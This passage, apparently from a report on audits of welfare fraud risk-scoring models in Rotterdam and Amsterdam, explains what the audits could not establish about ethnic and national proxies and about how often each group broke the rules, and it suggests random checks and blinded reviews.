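Neither audit tested how well all the inputs together predicted ethnicity or nationality, so the amount of group information available to the models is unknown. The audits also did not compare the models' predictions with group-averaged ones, which would have shown how much the scores depended on inferring a person's group. In Rotterdam, the journalists lacked the necessary data. Amsterdam had applicants' nationalities and the results of its investigations, so the city could have tried this comparison itself, but the totals it gave the journalists were not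 detailed enough for them to do so.

The audits also could not establish how often people in each group broke the rules. Rotterdam withheld the results of its investigations, and Amsterdam's results reflected the judgement of its own staff. Random checks would show what investigators find when the model does not choose the cases. A city could test whether investigators treat groups differently by having several of them assess the same files with the applicant's name and nationality hidden.
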